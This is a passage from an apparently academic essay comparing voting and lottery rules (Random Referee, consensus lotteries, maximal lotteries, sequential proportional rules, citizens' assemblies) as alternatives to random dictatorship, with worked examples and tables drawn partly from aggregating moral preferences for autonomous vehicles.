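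People disagreed more in data from a kidney allocation study and from the Pittsburgh food charity, with average angles of 57 and 62 degrees, but the five rules still produced very similar results on the full data. Averaging is therefore a serious problem only for populations more divided than these, or for questions on which people are unusually far apart.

### Two proposers and a referee

Some rules still use chance but make an extreme result less likely. In *Random Dictators with a Random Referee*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2018) proposed drawing three voters at random. Two each name their favourite option, and the third, the referee, chooses between those options.

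To see what the referee adds, suppose that 100 people are choosing a site for a clinic. Ninety-nine live in a small village, one lives a kilometre away, and everyone wants the clinic near their own home. The total distance people have to travel is about 1 kilometre if the clinic is in the village and 99 kilometres if it is at the remote site.

| | Chance of the remote site | Average total distance | Average squared distance |
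|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 1% | 1.98 km | 99 |
| Random Referee | 0.03% | 1.03 km | 3.9 |

Under Random Referee, the remote site wins only if the person living there fills at least two of the three roles, which can happen because the same voter can be drawn more than once. Squaring the distance gives extra weight to very bad results, so the last column measures risk as well as the average.

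Fain and colleagues proved general bounds for problems like this, in which options are judged by their distance from each voter. They compared the expected total distance under each rule with the lowest possible total. The ratio is at most 3 for random dictatorship and at most about 4.58 for Random Referee, though the true worst case for Random Referee may be lower. If the totals are squared before the expectation is taken, the ratio is at most 21 for Random Referee. For random dictatorship, and for any other rule that asks only for voters' top few choices, the squared ratio has no fixed limit and grows with the number of options.

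Adding the referee therefore addresses much of the complaint that random dictatorship is too risky. In the earlier example, where one voter in a million would choose a disaster, the chance of disaster falls to about three in a trillion.

But this protection against rare views also works against ordinary minorities. With two options, the one favoured by most of the three drawn voters wins. In the 70–30 case, the minority's chance of winning falls from 30 to 21.6 per cent, so the rule no longer gives people expected proportional voice.

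In the compromise case, B's chance rises only from 20 to about 23 per cent, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer it to A and 60 prefer it to C. If nobody ranked B first, nobody would propose it, so the referee could never choose it.

Gibbard's theorem implies that voters can sometimes gain by lying under this rule, a possibility Fain and colleagues did not study. Suppose that in a large electorate 30 per cent of voters rank the options A, B, C, another 30 per cent B, C, A, and 40 per cent C, B, A. Hana belongs to the first group and gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0. If she is drawn as a proposer, naming A gives her an expected utility of 0.70, because A usually loses when the other proposal is C. Naming B gives her 0.77, because B usually beats C.

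### Moving a share of the chance to a compromise

In a 2012 paper, Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons described a rule that keeps the drawn ballot as a fallback. Each voter names two options, one as a possible consensus and one as a favourite. If everyone names the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, an official draws one ballot and the group adopts the favourite on it.

This solves the problem of the two voters who both value the compromise, B, at 0.9 but can't trust each other to vote for it. Each can safely name B as the consensus and their own favourite as the fallback. If either withholds agreement, the draw goes ahead and is worth only 0.5 to each, so naming B is an equilibrium and the voters don't need a contract.

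A single voter can block the consensus, and in a country of ten million people, someone would. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) develops methods that also work with partial agreement. In one, voters make conditional commitments, such as accepting B if at least 70 per cent of the others do. Each voter's equal share of the probability then goes to the most widely accepted option among those the voter accepts.

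In the compromise case, if everyone accepts B on condition that the others do too, B is certain to win. If 30 of 100 voters insist on C whatever the others do, and the other 70 are willing to accept B with only 70 supporters, B has a 70 per cent chance of winning and C has 30 per cent. People who refuse to compromise therefore control only their own share of the probability.

Among the rules that use chance, this approach best addresses Zeckhauser's complaint that drawing a single ballot misses compromises, and it still gives voters a proportional voice in expectation.

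The rule isn't strategy-proof. Voters may withhold support from a compromise to see whether others will settle for an option the holdouts prefer, and if too many do this, the compromise fails. The rule also only helps if a compromise is among the options. In the 70–30 case, with only X and Y available, it gives X a 70 per cent chance and Y a 30 per cent chance, just as random dictatorship does. Every objection to a single draw would therefore still apply to a choice between two victims.

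### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery uses chance only when majority preferences form a cycle. An official counts how many voters prefer each option to each other option. If one option beats every other, it wins for certain. Otherwise, the rule picks a lottery over the options that no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. If three options each beat one rival and lose to the other by equal margins, each has a one-third chance of winning.

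In the compromise case, B beats both A and C by 60 to 40, so it wins without a random draw. This result is a clear improvement on both random dictatorship and counting first choices, neither of which is likely to select B.

In the 70–30 case, X is certain to win. If 51 voters rank the options A, B, C and 49 rank them C, B, A, then A is certain to win because it beats each rival by two votes, even if all 100 voters think B is nearly as good as their favourite. Maximal lotteries therefore give up proportionality and, like majority rule, take no account of how strongly people feel. They suit people who object to random dictatorship because it can overrule a majority, but not those who favour it because it stops majorities from always overruling minorities.

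### Sharing out a series of decisions

If voters have many decisions to make, they can give a minority its share without using chance. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* adapts three rules first designed for electing committees. In each round, voters approve one or more options, and the rules track which voters have already got their way.

**Sequential Phragmén** divides a load of one unit among the winning option's supporters in each decision. It picks the option that minimizes the highest running total among the voters who would share the new load. Suppose the 70–30 split occurs in ten decisions in a row. After X wins twice, each of its supporters has a load of 2/70, or 0.029. A third win would raise this to 0.043, whereas a win for Y would give each of its supporters only 0.033, so Y wins the third decision.

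**The Method of Equal Shares** gives each voter an equal budget and sets the same price for every decision. It picks the option whose supporters can cover that price with the smallest contribution each. The majority can split the price among more people, so it wins until its money runs out.

**Proportional Approval Voting** chooses all the outcomes together. Each voter's first win adds 1 to the total score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and the rule selects the set of outcomes with the highest total. The diminishing scores favour voters who have won less often.

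| Rule | What it must know in advance | Which of ten decisions the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | The third, the sixth, and either the ninth or the tenth |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of decisions | The last three |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Every option and every vote | Any three |

All three rules give the 30 voters exactly three wins. With ten separate draws, they would also win three on average, but could easily win one or five.

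The formal guarantees cover groups that nobody has identified beforehand. Under Sequential Phragmén, if a group has 30 per cent of the voters and agrees in half of 100 rounds, at least 15 decisions must have the approval of some member, though not necessarily the same member each time. Proportional Approval Voting guarantees more, because at least one member must approve of 15 decisions. The Method of Equal Shares gives this stronger kind of guarantee only to groups that agree in every round. The table shows why, since a minority that agreed on only the first seven decisions would win none of them.

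The paper tests the rules on artificial electorates and on real votes. The artificial voters were points on a map, usually in separate clusters, and approved the options closest to them in each of 50 decisions. Picking the most approved option each time produced the highest average satisfaction, but in two of the four types of electorate it left the least satisfied quarter of voters with almost none. The proportional rules gave these voters much more but lowered the average, and Proportional Approval Voting usually lowered it the least.

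The real votes came from elections in California and Colorado in 2020 and 2022, where people vote on many offices and ballot measures at once. One set covered 41 districts of Shasta County, California, with an average of 32 questions and 1,682 voters each, and another covered 14 counties in Colorado. In both, the usual count distributed satisfaction less equally than any of the proportional rules. In the Moral Machine test, each country's model cast a vote. The proportional rules again produced more equal results than one model trained on everybody's answers, unless the voters already had similar views.

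These rules cannot help when there is only one decision. A 30 per cent minority is entitled to 0.3 of a decision, which rounds down to zero, so all three rules pick X. The minority is guaranteed a win only if there are at least four decisions. A government could try to create a series by splitting the rules for vehicles into separate questions, but German law leaves only two or three of the Moral Machine's questions open, and the answers must still be consistent with one another.

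Treating each accident as a round would eventually supply enough decisions, but it would be hard to defend to the victims, because whether a car swerved would depend on how many earlier accidents had been decided as the majority preferred. Under Sequential Phragmén, anyone who had kept track of those decisions would know that the third accident would be decided as the minority preferred. A random draw at least gives the people in every accident the same odds.

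Voters can also gain by hiding their support for an option that will win anyway. Suppose all 100 voters agree on one decision before the 70–30 disputes begin. If the 30 who will later be in the minority pretend not to care, that decision counts against only the other 70, and the minority wins the second dispute instead of the third.

### Assemblies drawn by lot

A society could also draw many people at random and have them discuss the question before they decide. Feffer and colleagues cite two papers arguing that deliberation combined with voting can lead to better outcomes than voting alone. Citizens' assemblies combine the two. Organisers recruit a sample of the public, who hear evidence from experts and campaigners, debate the question and vote on recommendations.

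Ireland used an assembly to consider abortion, a moral question on which people were deeply divided. In 2016, its parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members of the public, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. The members spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution then prohibited in almost all circumstances. In April 2017, 87 per cent of those voting opposed keeping the constitutional provision as it was, and 64 per cent supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee considered the recommendations, and in May 2018 the public voted by 66.4 per cent to remove the provision. The assembly and the public answered different questions, so the similar percentages don't prove that the sample mirrored the electorate, but the assembly's recommendations were clearly not an accident of who was selected.

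An assembly avoids several objections to letting a single drawn voter decide. Its members have time to learn the facts, must give each other reasons, and can look for a compromise that was not on the original list. The organisers can publish the evidence, and no member decides alone. In Ireland, citizens then voted on whether to accept the assembly's result.

This disadvantages the minority, much as Random Referee does. If the members end with a majority vote, a larger sample gives a minority view less chance of winning. The following figures assume that 30 per cent of the public hold the minority view and that discussion changes nobody's mind.

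| People drawn | Chance that the minority view has a majority among them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% |
| 9 | 9.9% |
| 25 | 1.7% |
| 99 | 0.002% |

A sample of one is random dictatorship, while sampling 99 people gives almost the same result as a vote of the whole population. The minority would usually have between 21 and 39 per cent of the members of an assembly, so the others would have to listen to it, but it would lose unless it persuaded some of them.

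An assembly could require the support of, say, three quarters of its members. A minority of 30 per cent could then usually block a proposal, so the majority would have to bargain. But if they failed to agree, the existing rule would stay in force, which favours the side that prefers it. On a new question, such as how vehicles should behave in emergencies, there may be no existing rule, in which case manufacturers would decide by default.

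Random selection also loses some of its fairness because people can decline to give up several weekends. Those who accept are likely to be more interested in politics or to have fewer family duties. Organisers can balance a sample by age, sex and region, but balancing it by moral outlook is much harder. This problem is smaller with a single drawn ballot because filling in a ballot takes little time.

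### Comparing the rules

The table shows how each rule fares against the objections to random dictatorship. "Share in expectation" means that a group can expect to win contested decisions in proportion to its size, and "share in fact" means that it actually wins about that proportion.

| Rule | Honest voting | Share in expectation | Share in fact | Finds compromises | Depends on one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
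| Random dictatorship, one draw | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the drawn voter ranks one first | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise median | Yes for individuals, not for groups | No | No | Yes on a single scale, not always on several | No |
| Logarithmic rule for exchange rates | Open question | No | No | Yes | No |
| Angular mean | No | With two honest groups and evenly spread cases | Over many such cases | Yes | No |
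| Random Referee | No | No | No | Rarely | No, except when one voter fills two roles |
| Partial consensus | No | Yes | No, if the sides can't agree | Yes, if enough voters accept one | Only when the draw falls to someone who won't compromise |
| Maximal lottery | No | No | No | If a majority prefers it to each rival | No |
| Sequential proportional rules | No | Over a series | Over a series | If enough voters approve one | No |
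| Citizens' assembly with a majority vote | Not guaranteed | No | No | Often, through discussion | No |
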